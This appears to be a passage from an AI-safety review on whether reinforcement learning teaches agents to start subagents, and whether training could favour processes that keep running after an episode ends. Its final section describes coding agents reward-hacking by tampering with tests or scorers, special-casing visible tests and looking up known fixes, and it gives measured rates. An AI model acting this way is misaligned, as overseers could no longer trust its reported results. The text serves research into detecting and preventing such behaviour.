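Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys methods for training groups of cooperating models and observes that credit becomes diffuse in a long rollout. If a single final reward is spread evenly over every decision, each decision's contribution becomes harder to detect as the number of decisions grows. Zhang offers no proof or rate, but cites unstable training when researchers applied GRPO unchanged to groups of agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, also finds that the problem worsens as training moves from single chains of reasoning to agents and then to groups of agents.

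How much this hurts delegation depends on whether the extra decisions reduce the effect of starting a subagent. If a rollout's outcome depends equally on ten decisions, each might shift the chance of success by 5 points. With a thousand such decisions, each might shift it by 0.05 points, and detecting the effect of one would take 10,000 times as many rollouts. But starting a subagent can matter far more than a typical decision. If it still adds 10 points, the calculation with 10,000 rollouts holds whether a rollout has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand, because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is bounded. Longer rollouts still use more compute, so the same compute budget allows fewer of them.

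Zhang also observes that the effect of starting a subagent can't be identified unless the policy sometimes starts one and sometimes doesn't in comparable situations. Comparing rollouts that delegate with those that don't is misleading if the policy delegates mostly when an attempt is already going badly. GRPO's groups control for differences between tasks, but not for differences that arise partway through attempts at the same task.

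Suppose half of the attempts at one timetable reach a dead end. From there, continuing alone succeeds 10 per cent of the time and starting a subagent succeeds 30 per cent. Attempts that avoid the dead end succeed 90 per cent of the time without help. If the policy delegates in half of its dead ends, attempts that delegate succeed 30 per cent of the time and the others about 63 per cent. Delegation therefore looks harmful, even though it triples the chance of recovering from a dead end.

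The policy gradient still favours delegation from a dead end on average. The overall success rate is 55 per cent, so before GRPO divides by σ, delegating from a dead end has an average advantage of −0.25 and continuing alone has −0.45. Both are negative, but the two options compete for the same probability, so delegation becomes more likely because its advantage is less negative. This works only if the policy tries both options, since otherwise training has no comparison from which to learn whether the subagent helps.

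The negative updates could still make delegation rarer in other situations, because all decisions share the same weights. Long rollouts also almost never reach exactly the same situation twice, so the comparison depends on the network treating similar situations alike.

### Learned critics

A critic is a second network, trained to predict the later reward from a partly finished rollout. Suppose it predicts a 50 per cent chance of a clash-free timetable before the policy starts a subagent and a 60 per cent chance just afterwards. The decision can then get credit for the 10-point rise immediately, and a mistake an hour later does not count against it.

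Shen and colleagues describe the usual way of combining such predictions, called generalized advantage estimation. Each step contributes a term equal to the change in the critic's prediction plus any reward received, and the method sums these terms, weighting the one l steps later by (γλ)^l. The sum includes the full later reward and all its noise when λ = 1, but only the first term when λ = 0.

A poor critic can bring back the problem of delay. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a change in the critic's prediction 100 tokens after the decision has a weight of only 0.6 per cent. If the prediction rises only when the finished timetable comes back, thousands of tokens after the decision to delegate, that decision gets almost no credit. GRPO avoids this by giving the final result to every token. It also needs no critic. Shen and colleagues say a critic must be about as capable as the policy, which roughly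 doubles memory and computing, and can become unstable when rewards are rare.

A critic also has to learn the value of delegation from the same rollouts as the policy. It may learn a pattern across many tasks, which would reduce the noise, but if none of the rollouts include delegation, they provide no evidence of what delegation is worth.

### Counterfactual comparisons and COLLATOR

Another remedy is to change one decision, run the task again and compare the rewards. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train an orchestrator, a policy that decides when to start subagents and what to give them. For each task, the orchestrator writes a plan that lists the subagents that will carry it out, the job of each, the size of the model it runs on and whose results it receives. The reward combines a score for a correct answer, a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for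 complicated plans.

Ordinary GRPO gives every token of the plan the same advantage. To find out which parts mattered, the method makes one edit at a time: it removes a connection between two subagents, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or moves a subagent to a smaller model. It then runs the edited plan and computes

ΔR = R(original plan) − R(edited plan).

Training makes the original wording of that field more likely relative to the edited wording if ΔR is positive, and less likely if ΔR is negative. This part of the update uses the rest of the plan only as context. The method ignores very small differences in reward and caps the influence of large ones.

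On three question-answering benchmarks, the comparisons raised accuracy modestly over GRPO alone and reduced the number of tokens the subagents used.

| Benchmark | GRPO alone | With comparisons | Change in subagents' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.1% | 84.3% | −15.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.4% | 94.3% | −10.2% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 85.4% | 86.2% | −31.7% |

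The AQuA test has 254 questions, so the gain there is two more correct answers. The token savings are more convincing. But training used 21.6 per cent more tokens because of the extra runs, and doubling the weight on the comparisons reduced accuracy on all three benchmarks to below that of GRPO alone.

Demonstrations mattered far more than finer-grained credit assignment. Chen, Liu and colleagues first trained the orchestrator on examples of working plans. Without that step, accuracy on MMLU after reinforcement learning was only 48.5 per cent. Much of the difference probably came from plans that would not run, but the result suggests that an orchestrator has to produce workable delegation plans before better credit assignment can help much.

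None of the three edits tests whether to use subagents at all. A designer could test that by saving the computer's state just before the decision and continuing from it both with and without a subagent. In the example with success rates of 50 and 60 per cent, about 200 continuations of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, 400 in all instead of 10,000 ordinary rollouts. This test would also give credit for deciding not to start a subagent. As of May 2026, Zhang found no surveyed method that did so.

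The method is more efficient because it forces the rare choice, so the designer has to know which choice to force. That is easy in grade (a), where the designers supply the subagent tool. It is much harder when the policy builds a search program or trains a model that nobody expected. Running everything twice also takes a lot of computation on long tasks, and Zhang notes that the computation needed to compare individual messages grows at least in proportion to their number.

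### Rewards after the episode ends

The policy gradient sums rewards only up to the end of the episode. Any reward a successor receives after that is not part of R(τ), so it cannot strengthen the decision to create the successor. Leaving a process running may even lower R(τ) slightly if it takes time or compute from the work being rewarded.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training actively pressures the model to optimize. This span may differ from what developers call an episode, and finding it requires checking how the updates work. If attempts share a server, for instance, a process left behind by one attempt may raise the reward of the next. Plain GRPO credits that reward to the later attempt's tokens, not to the decision that started the process.

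### How an outer training loop can reach across episodes

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a second layer of training can bring back incentives that the first layer leaves out. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning its users' tastes, or by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away is present if doing so would improve performance, but hidden if the training method would not lead the system to act on it.

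One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained agents only on the immediate reward, so the agents should have learned to defect. With ordinary policy-gradient training, they almost always did.

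The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The inner training still used only the immediate reward, but agents that happened to cooperate had higher scores at each comparison, so the outer loop copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating. Cooperation was more likely when comparisons were more frequent and when populations were larger, because a larger population was more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent to copy.

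A longer time horizon explains part of this result. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient loop, cooperation appeared only if that loop added up rewards over more than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. This is likely because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, could also wrongly credit the current action with that benefit, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

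In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another, mostly prevented such effects in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

A similar route could exist for grade (c) delegation. Suppose developers train several versions of a policy, each on its own server, and keep the version with the best recent scores. If one version's background processes survive between episodes and improve its later timetables, the developers may select that version even though no single update rewarded the processes. Deleting everything on the server after each episode would prevent this, unless the processes had already spread beyond it.

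However, outer loops are weak at finding rare behaviour. Picking the best of ten versions can make a trait at most ten times as common in one round, so selection would do little for a behaviour that every version tries once in a hundred million rollouts. The experiments were also designed to favour the effect: the agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number and only two possible moves, one of which was cooperation. The evidence shows that selection can strengthen a behaviour whose benefits come after the inner reward, but not that it would discover a self-running optimizer.

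### Longer episodes

Lengthening the episode is a more direct way to reward slow processes. A three-hour search can earn full credit in an eight-hour episode. *Scheming AIs* makes the related point that a model whose goals are limited to the current episode can behave much like one with long-term plans if the episode is long enough.

Longer episodes also increase the running time needed for learning. Ten thousand rollouts take 10,000 hours if each lasts one hour, and 80,000 if each lasts eight. A fixed budget therefore allows fewer long rollouts, and with fewer rollouts, training would probably detect only large gains from delegation, such as those on tasks that the policy cannot finish alone.

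Even with long episodes, training may not penalize a policy for leaving a successor running after the episode ends. Unless the scoring checks for leftover processes, the policy earns the same reward whether its search program stops when it submits the timetable or continues indefinitely. Training that rewards building optimizers within the episode could therefore produce some that keep running afterwards, even though it never rewards what they do then.

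## Models trained by reinforcement learning to use subagents

The most direct evidence on whether training leads models to delegate comes from grade (a), in which the designers supply the subagents. Several teams have trained language models to decide when to start subagents, what to ask of them and how to combine their answers. The teams wanted faster and more accurate agents, and most did not compare training that encourages delegation with training that does not. Their results still show how much help each model got and, in some cases, what happened to delegation once training rewarded only the final answer.

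### Kimi K2.5 and serial collapse

Zhang considers Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. According to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the company's report on this trillion-parameter open model, the orchestrator has ordinary tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus two more. One creates a subagent with its own instructions, and the other gives it a task. The second tool's description advises launching several agents at once "whenever possible".

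Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of the model from intermediate stages of training, so their answers were part of the environment. Training everything together would have made credit hard to assign, because some subagents can do their jobs badly when the final answer is correct, or well when it is wrong.

The orchestrator could still fail to learn to delegate because of serial collapse, in which it stops using subagents and works alone. Moonshot describes this as a local optimum and says that feedback from independent subagents is delayed, sparse and constantly changing.

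An orchestrator could get stuck working alone even if it would eventually do better by delegating. Suppose it solves 50 per cent of its tasks alone but only 45 per cent with subagents, because its instructions to them are still vague. Each update then tends to make delegation rarer, which leaves the orchestrator with less practice at writing instructions. With enough practice, it might have solved 65 per cent. The cause is the lower reward from delegation at the orchestrator's current level of skill, rather than a lack of exploration, since the policy may delegate in half of its rollouts at first.

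Moonshot's remedy was to add two bonuses to the reward:

r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish.

The first term, r_perf, scores the final result. The second, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, so that it keeps trying them. On its own, this bonus would encourage what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The third term, r_finish, therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks, which is one reason to phase the bonuses out. Moonshot reduced their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training so that the policy would end up being optimized only for r_perf.

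In the example, a bonus of 0.1 for delegating would turn a disadvantage of 0.05 into an advantage of 0.05. The orchestrator would then delegate more and get the practice it needs. If its success rate with subagents rose to 65 per cent, delegation would yield 0.15 more reward on average than direct work even without the bonus, and training could remove the bonus without making the orchestrator stop delegating.

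Moonshot's limit on each attempt also favoured delegation. It applied to critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose a task requires checking 20 websites, at ten steps each. An orchestrator working alone needs 200 steps, while one that starts 20 subagents together needs only 11. Under a limit of 100, only the orchestrator that delegates can finish. Extra subagents help little unless they shorten the longest branch, but the limit does not count total work, so it has the same loophole as the limits on time and computer cycles discussed earlier.

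Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its budget. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning before combining them. Others involved analysing long documents or downloading large batches of files. Moonshot never told the orchestrator in the prompts to work in parallel, but it designed the tasks to favour parallel work.

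During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually. The bonuses, the step limit and the choice of tasks all encouraged this, so the rise can't show which of them was necessary.

Nor does Kimi K2.5 show what a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model would do. Its objective contains the term

τ·(log π(y) − log π_old(y))²

for each token, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the current batch and τ is a coefficient. Like the other limits on single updates described earlier, this term does not charge for the total change over many updates.

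### How much the subagents helped Kimi K2.5

Moonshot tested the finished model with and without subagents on three benchmarks. BrowseComp tasks require finding facts that are hard to find on the web, WideSearch tasks require tables of information from many sources, and the company's own Swarm Bench contains very large research, download, reading and writing tasks.

| Benchmark | One agent | With subagents | Gain |
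|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | +17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | +6.3 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | +16.7 |

On WideSearch, the subagents also reduced the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of between 3 and 4.5.

Most of the gain on BrowseComp probably came from not running out of context. In the one-agent test, any attempt that exceeded the model's context window counted as a failure. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history each time it became too long, its score rose to 74.9 per cent, which recovered about 80 per cent of the gain from subagents. The remaining 3.5 points are a better estimate of what delegation adds when a policy has another way to manage its context. A policy in training might find an alternative like this before it learns to delegate, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did better on some programming tasks just by checking its work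 more carefully.

These comparisons measure how much subagents help a model that has already learned to use them. They do not show whether the orchestrator needed the bonus, which would require comparing training with and without it.

### Training without a bonus

LEAD-RL, the method in *From Delegation to Coordination*, comes closer to such a test because its reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, with no bonus for starting subagents, saving steps or working in parallel. The objective also includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.001.

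The main experiments used Ling-3-Flash, an open model with 124 billion parameters. Before this training, giving the model subagents changed its accuracy on BrowseComp from 59.0 to 58.0 per cent. The model delegated readily, and working in parallel shortened its attempts by a factor of 1.69 compared with doing the same steps in sequence. But there was no measurable gain in accuracy, as in the example of the orchestrator with vague instructions.

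The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples and compared three ways of continuing with reinforcement learning. In the first, they updated only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, as Moonshot did. In the second, they trained both and gave every subagent the same credit as the team. The third, LEAD-RL, also trains both, but a separate model labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. These labels prevent a helpful report from losing credit because the team failed, or a harmful one from gaining credit because the team succeeded.

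| Training | Accuracy on BrowseComp | Critical steps per question | Speed-up from parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 72.50% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Orchestrator-only reinforcement learning | 70.39% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Joint training, shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Joint training, report-level credit | 73.49% | 244 | 1.71 |

Supervised training produced almost all of the improvement, raising accuracy with subagents from 58.0 to 72.5 per cent. The best form of reinforcement learning added about one more point, and the other two forms lowered accuracy. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the difference between two independent scores in this range has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Comparing the models on the same questions makes the estimates somewhat more precise, but none of the differences in accuracy between the four versions is clearly larger than chance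 would produce. The fall in critical steps from 403 to 244 is more striking, especially because the reward did not favour speed.

The speed-up column is better evidence than accuracy of whether delegation lasts. A value of 1 would mean that no subagents worked in parallel. All three forms of reinforcement learning ended with a higher speed-up than the supervised starting point, so none of them caused serial collapse, even without a bonus. The orchestrator-only run is particularly informative because its subagents were frozen, like Moonshot's. But the runs were short, with 34 or 35 recorded updates for the two weaker forms and 60 for LEAD-RL, at 128 orchestrator rollouts per update. A slow decline in delegation might not have shown up in so few updates.

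The fully trained model scored 66.5 per cent alone and 73.5 per cent with subagents, a gap of 7 points where there had been none before training. With such a gap, task reward alone favours continued delegation. This supports part of the explanation of serial collapse given above, since it shows that training can make delegation useful when it was not before. However, the supervised examples produced most of this gap, and the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning could have produced it alone.

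The KL penalty was too weak to test whether such a penalty prevents delegation. With a coefficient of 0.001, a one-percentage-point advantage for delegating makes the odds of delegating under the optimal policy about 22,000 times higher than under the reference policy. Also, if the reference policy was the supervised model, which already used subagents, delegating as often as that model did would have added nothing to the penalty.

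The small number of rollouts is another reason to doubt that this training could have discovered delegation from scratch. LEAD-RL's 60 updates used 7,680 orchestrator rollouts. If learning a rare behaviour takes about 35 successes, as in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model would have had to delegate successfully in about one of every 220 rollouts from the start.

### Starting without demonstrations

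Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used no supervised examples of delegation in *WideSeek-R1*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both orchestrator and subagent to fill in tables with information from many sources. Their objective has no KL penalty. Over 150 updates, subagent calls rose from an average of 7.2 to 14.1 per task. With subagents, the score on WideSearch, which penalizes both missing and wrong table entries, rose from 31.2 to 40.0 per cent.

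The training setup also encouraged delegation in other ways. The orchestrator's only tool was for starting subagents, so it could not search the web itself. Its prompt contained instructions for dividing a problem and two worked examples. Xu and colleagues also added 0.05 to the reward if an attempt used a search or browsing tool at least once, which only the subagents could do. The orchestrator could still answer from memory, but this would rarely earn much reward on questions about dozens of little-known facts.

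The small bonus probably does not explain why the number of calls doubled, because it rewarded only the first use of a search tool. If the untrained model already started about seven subagents per task, nearly every attempt would have earned the bonus, and a reward that every attempt in a group receives has no effect under GRPO. The number of calls must have grown mostly because the extra calls led to better answers, or as a side effect of other changes, such as the longer interactions that training encouraged.

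Delegation also helped from the beginning on these tasks. The untrained model scored 20.1 per cent alone and 31.2 per cent with subagents. A separate model trained to work alone reached 28.1 per cent, still below the untrained model with subagents. The tasks probably explain part of the contrast with Ling-3-Flash. A table with 30 rows divides easily into independent searches, while many BrowseComp questions have a single answer that takes a long chain of searches to find.

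*WideSeek-R1* shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen delegation without demonstrations when the starting model already delegates and benefits from it. The prompt and the choice of tools made delegation common before the first update, so training did not have to discover it.

In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model specialized for web research, a subagent tool and instructions that encouraged delegation. The model never called the tool and behaved exactly as it had without it. The earlier guess that a model would delegate successfully about once in 100 attempts was too high for this model, at least on these tasks.

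Supervised training got the model to delegate. Lan and colleagues collected transcripts from models that did delegate under the same instructions, kept only orchestrator transcripts with correct final answers and trained the model to imitate them. Subagent calls then made up more than 70 per cent of the orchestrator's tool calls on BrowseComp, and its score rose from 43.4 to 68.1 per cent. The training did more than teach delegation, since it also raised the model's score without subagents from about 43.5 to 52.0 per cent on a 200-question sample.

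Lan and colleagues conclude that delegation requires explicit training and does not emerge from instructions alone. That is true of Tongyi DeepResearch, but they did not test whether reinforcement learning could have produced delegation. A model that never calls a subagent in an evaluation might still do so occasionally in training. If it makes no calls in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would give about 3,000 calls in a million rollouts. Training might discover delegation from those calls if enough of them helped, but at the same rate the 7,680 rollouts used for LEAD-RL would contain only about 23.

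Other models delegated more readily. On the same sample of 200 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47.7 per cent without the subagent tool, 50.0 per cent with a bare description of it, and 57.7 per cent with the full instructions. The full instructions made it delegate much more often. They told the orchestrator to explain why each subtask mattered and what information it already had, and required subagents to cite their sources. Before any reinforcement learning, a developer can therefore use instructions to change both how often a model delegates and how much it gains from delegating.

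### When models delegate too much

A model that has learned to delegate may do so even when it gains nothing. Moonshot added r_finish to prevent useless subagents. Xu and colleagues describe a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps starting subagents without improving its answer. They reduced this by averaging the update over all the agents in an attempt, so that attempts with many subagents would not dominate training. They also prevented subagents from starting their own subagents, because this had severely destabilized training.

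Released models differ greatly in how often they delegate. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, counted subagents in a test set-up called the Ramp harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started them in 89 per cent of its attempts, at an average of 4.9 per task. Kimi K2.7 Code and Muse Spark 1.1 did so in 37 to 40 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B in 12 or 13 per cent.

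The models that delegated most did not gain most from the harness. Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 both used subagents heavily, but the harness lowered Fable 5's score by 0.8 points and raised GLM-5.2's by 0.5. Only Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69 per cent of its attempts, had a statistically reliable gain. The benchmark's analysis therefore attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better performance. The evidence is suggestive, but the comparison was between whole harnesses, which may differ in other ways, and subagents can save time without raising the score.

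If the analysis is right, a model that habitually delegates can also do so on tasks where delegation has little value. Reinforcement learning could produce this habit if it rewards delegation on large tasks and the behavior spreads to smaller ones through the shared weights, but so could supervised examples or a developer's instructions. Zhang notes that public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes how these products coordinate agents, but not whether reinforcement learning targets that coordination. Fable 5's high rate of delegation is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does on its own.

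In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether running more subagents makes an orchestrator better. They prompted ten models to lead teams on 400 problems, from finding the cause of a software failure to writing long surveys. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth in average accuracy, with 32.8 per cent, and GPT-5.4 ranked first, with 50.5 per cent.

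The result suggests that Kimi K2.5's tendency to work in parallel carried over to a new setting better than its skill did. But SwarmBench differed considerably from Moonshot's training. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer alone, and it could not see part of the task. Because every model had to delegate, the benchmark does not show which of them would have chosen to. On SwarmBench, combining the subagents' answers was usually harder for the models than dividing the work or assigning it.

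Reinforcement learning can also make delegation more selective. *EdgeWise* (2026) describes an agent on a local device that can pass work to a model in the cloud. Supervised training on demonstrations taught the agent how to format a request but not when to make one, so it delegated in too many situations. At the start of reinforcement learning, its decisions to delegate had a strongly negative average advantage, meaning they did worse on average than the alternatives. A reward for individual steps corrected the unhelpful requests, and the average rose towards zero.

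*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) restarts an attempt from a shared point with different plans, then rewards the plan whose later work uses fewer resources than the alternatives. It also rewards correct answers and plans that run without errors. Delegation is built into the workflow, so the model learns how to divide work and which agent to choose, but doesn't have to discover that it can delegate.

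### Does delegation need help to be learned?

The training studies differ in how they encouraged delegation, but none of them left its discovery to chance.

| Study | Supervised examples | Extra reward | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Tool use in general | For starting subagents and finishing subtasks, reduced to zero | Tasks and step limit that favour parallel work |
| LEAD-RL | Yes | None | Set-up for dividing and checking research |
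| WideSeek-R1 | None | 0.05 for any use of a search tool | Subagents are the only way to search; worked examples in the prompt |
| SearchSwarm | Yes, with no reinforcement learning | None | Instructions that encourage delegation |

Delegation may have to be taught. Tongyi DeepResearch never used its subagent tool until it was given examples, and Moonshot added a bonus to prevent its orchestrator from working alone. The small model in *WideSeek-R1* had no demonstrations, but it could search only through a subagent. If grade (a) delegation needs this much support, reinforcement learning seems unlikely to discover grades (b) and (c), for which nobody supplies a tool or a worked example.

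The other reading is that models need only a little help to learn to delegate. Moonshot removed its bonus during training, and its orchestrator still used subagents heavily. In the LEAD-RL experiments, orchestrators trained on final answers alone kept delegating. Qwen3-4B doubled its subagent calls after a prompt introduced the idea. Supervised data for newer models may also contain many transcripts of agents using subagents. A later model might then start reinforcement learning already inclined to delegate, even without a special reward, and training would only have to preserve delegation where it helps.

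The evidence fits the second reading better for models that already delegate, and the first for models that almost never do. It is weakest on what happens after a bonus disappears. Serial collapse could return as the bonus shrinks if the bonus was the main cause of the delegation and the orchestrator still did no better with subagents than without them. Moonshot's strong final results count against a complete collapse, but they do not show how delegation would have changed during long training without a bonus.

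An experiment could separate the two readings by repeating Moonshot's training with the same model, tools, tasks and step limit, but with λ₁ and λ₂ set to zero from the beginning. Each version would need several runs, because chance early in training can decide whether a rare behaviour survives. The researchers would record how often the orchestrator delegates before and throughout training. They would also continue the runs with the bonus long after it had reached zero.

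If the runs without a bonus ended in serial collapse while the others kept delegating after the bonus ended, the bonus would have been necessary for learning to delegate but not for continuing to do so. If both groups ended up delegating equally often, the bonus would only have made learning faster. If the runs with a bonus returned to working alone after it ended, task reward would not have been enough to sustain delegation. Repeating the comparison on ordinary tasks, with a limit on total computing, would show how much the specially designed tasks and the step limit contributed.

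A further version could test the KL penalty properly by using a reference model that rarely delegates, say once in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the gain from delegating is 0.178, the difference that Moonshot measured on BrowseComp. If the remaining failures are due to chance, the best policy under a β of 0.05 would delegate in only about 3 per cent of attempts. With the 3.5-point gain over a single agent that discards its history, the figure would be 0.2 per cent. At LEAD-RL's coefficient of 0.001, the best policy would delegate almost every time in both cases. A run with the larger coefficient could therefore end with a model that rarely delegates, even if its orchestrator discovered delegation early and used it well.

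## Coding agents that learned to edit tests or graders

The teams that trained orchestrators wanted them to delegate and helped them learn how. Developers do not want a coding agent to earn its reward by tampering with its tests, so an agent that learns to do this is better evidence of what reinforcement learning finds without encouragement. In many experiments, researchers still helped the agent, either by describing the trick in its prompt or by leaving examples of it in earlier training data. Such help raises the base probability of reward hacking, so these experiments are weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can discover on its own.

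### How tests score an agent, and ways around them

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a common way to build training tasks. The team finds a bug fix in a public code repository and restores the code to its state before the fix. The agent reads a description of the bug and edits the code. A script then runs tests on the edited code, and the reward depends only on whether it passes. The team checks that the old code fails the tests and the original fix passes them, but a wrong fix may pass them too.

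Suppose the bug makes a timetable program book two classes into one room, and the tests run the program on data from three schools. An agent could change the tests so that they no longer check for clashes. It could special-case the tests by adding code that recognizes the three schools and returns a prepared timetable for each. It could look up the original fix in the repository's history or on the internet. It could also tamper with the scoring script so that it records a pass whatever the program does.

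The Qwen team reviewed how often its model Qwen-Turbo did such things on training tasks. The model passed 60.0 per cent of its attempts overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the fix to suit the scorer | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Interfering with the scorer | 8.3% | 41.5% |
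| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off internet access on tasks that did not need it. This may be why searching the history did not raise the pass rate. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the scorer passed less often than average, but agents may tamper mainly after failing to fix the bug, so the lower rate does not show that tampering was useless. A policy may likewise delegate mainly when it has reached a dead end.

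Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how easily wrong fixes can pass tests. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared the patches' behaviour with that of the original fix. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent, and the later Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8 per cent on average. Tests that catch one policy's wrong fixes may therefore miss those of a more capable policy, although these models were told to look for weaknesses.

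### When the prompt or documents describe the trick

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave their models the most help. The system prompt described three ways to beat the tests: stopping them before any could fail, making every comparison succeed, and altering the reported results. They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard competition problems, for 500 GRPO updates each, with no KL penalty.

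The researchers also scored programs with a stricter set of tests that blocked all three tricks. They counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. In all four models, the ordinary pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, and almost all the programs that passed the ordinary tests were hacks. The problems were too hard for these models to solve without hacking, so hacking had almost the largest possible reward advantage over trying to solve them properly.

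The five versions of the prompt ranged from a request to hack to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it but did not prevent it, as expected if a prohibition lowers the base probability of a behaviour without changing its reward. After training with the strictest version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still identified the tricks as reward hacks when asked about them in general, but often described them as a way to prevent reward hacking when asked about using them itself.

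In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained the models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the tricks and called them misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, leaving out examples that contained terms related to the tricks. The prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking, and this time the objective included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. All four models still learned to hack within the 500 updates, though Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned later and hacked less often than the others.

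The controls help separate knowing about a trick from being rewarded for using it. Two models had reinforcement learning without the documents and rarely passed even the ordinary tests. A confirmed hack has to pass those tests, so they can rarely have hacked successfully. Models that had the documents but no reinforcement learning also rarely passed. The documents made the tricks likely enough for training to sample, and the reward then made them common. Without the documents, training seems not to have found the tricks, even though the tests had the same flaws.

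*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that permitted shortcuts. In one version, the researchers told Qwen3-8B that its only goal was to make the tests report success, by any means. About a fifth of the 173,561 attempts in their collection contained a shortcut, such as changing a test or writing in the expected answers. Under a neutral prompt that did not let the model edit the tests, 0.9 per cent of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut. The two figures come from different mixtures of tasks, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

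Training can still find shortcuts that appear in only 0.9 per cent of attempts. About 7 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one, and GRPO could reinforce it if it passed while most of the others failed. Shortcuts became dominant in the GRPO runs that Jiang and colleagues used to test a detector. A strong penalty based on the detector reduced the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

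### Traces in earlier training data

A developer can also accidentally teach a model to hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment where this can happen. The model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The reward during training depends on whether the test passes and the answer has the right format. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic solves the original problem, so they can count hacks exactly.

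Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that passed its test. About 1.2 per cent, roughly 190, passed only because o4-mini had cheated without being asked to, usually when it could not find a real solution.

Reinforcement learning then ran for about 500 or 600 updates. The hacking rate started close to zero, and the models that learned to hack did so within about 100 updates. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended up hacking in over 96 per cent of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their settings.

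So few examples could be enough because reinforcement learning draws many samples. If a model cheats in 1.2 per cent of its attempts, the same rate as in the examples, an update with 32 problems and eight attempts at each would contain about three hacks. Training would then reach 35 successes, the rough threshold in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world, in about a dozen updates.

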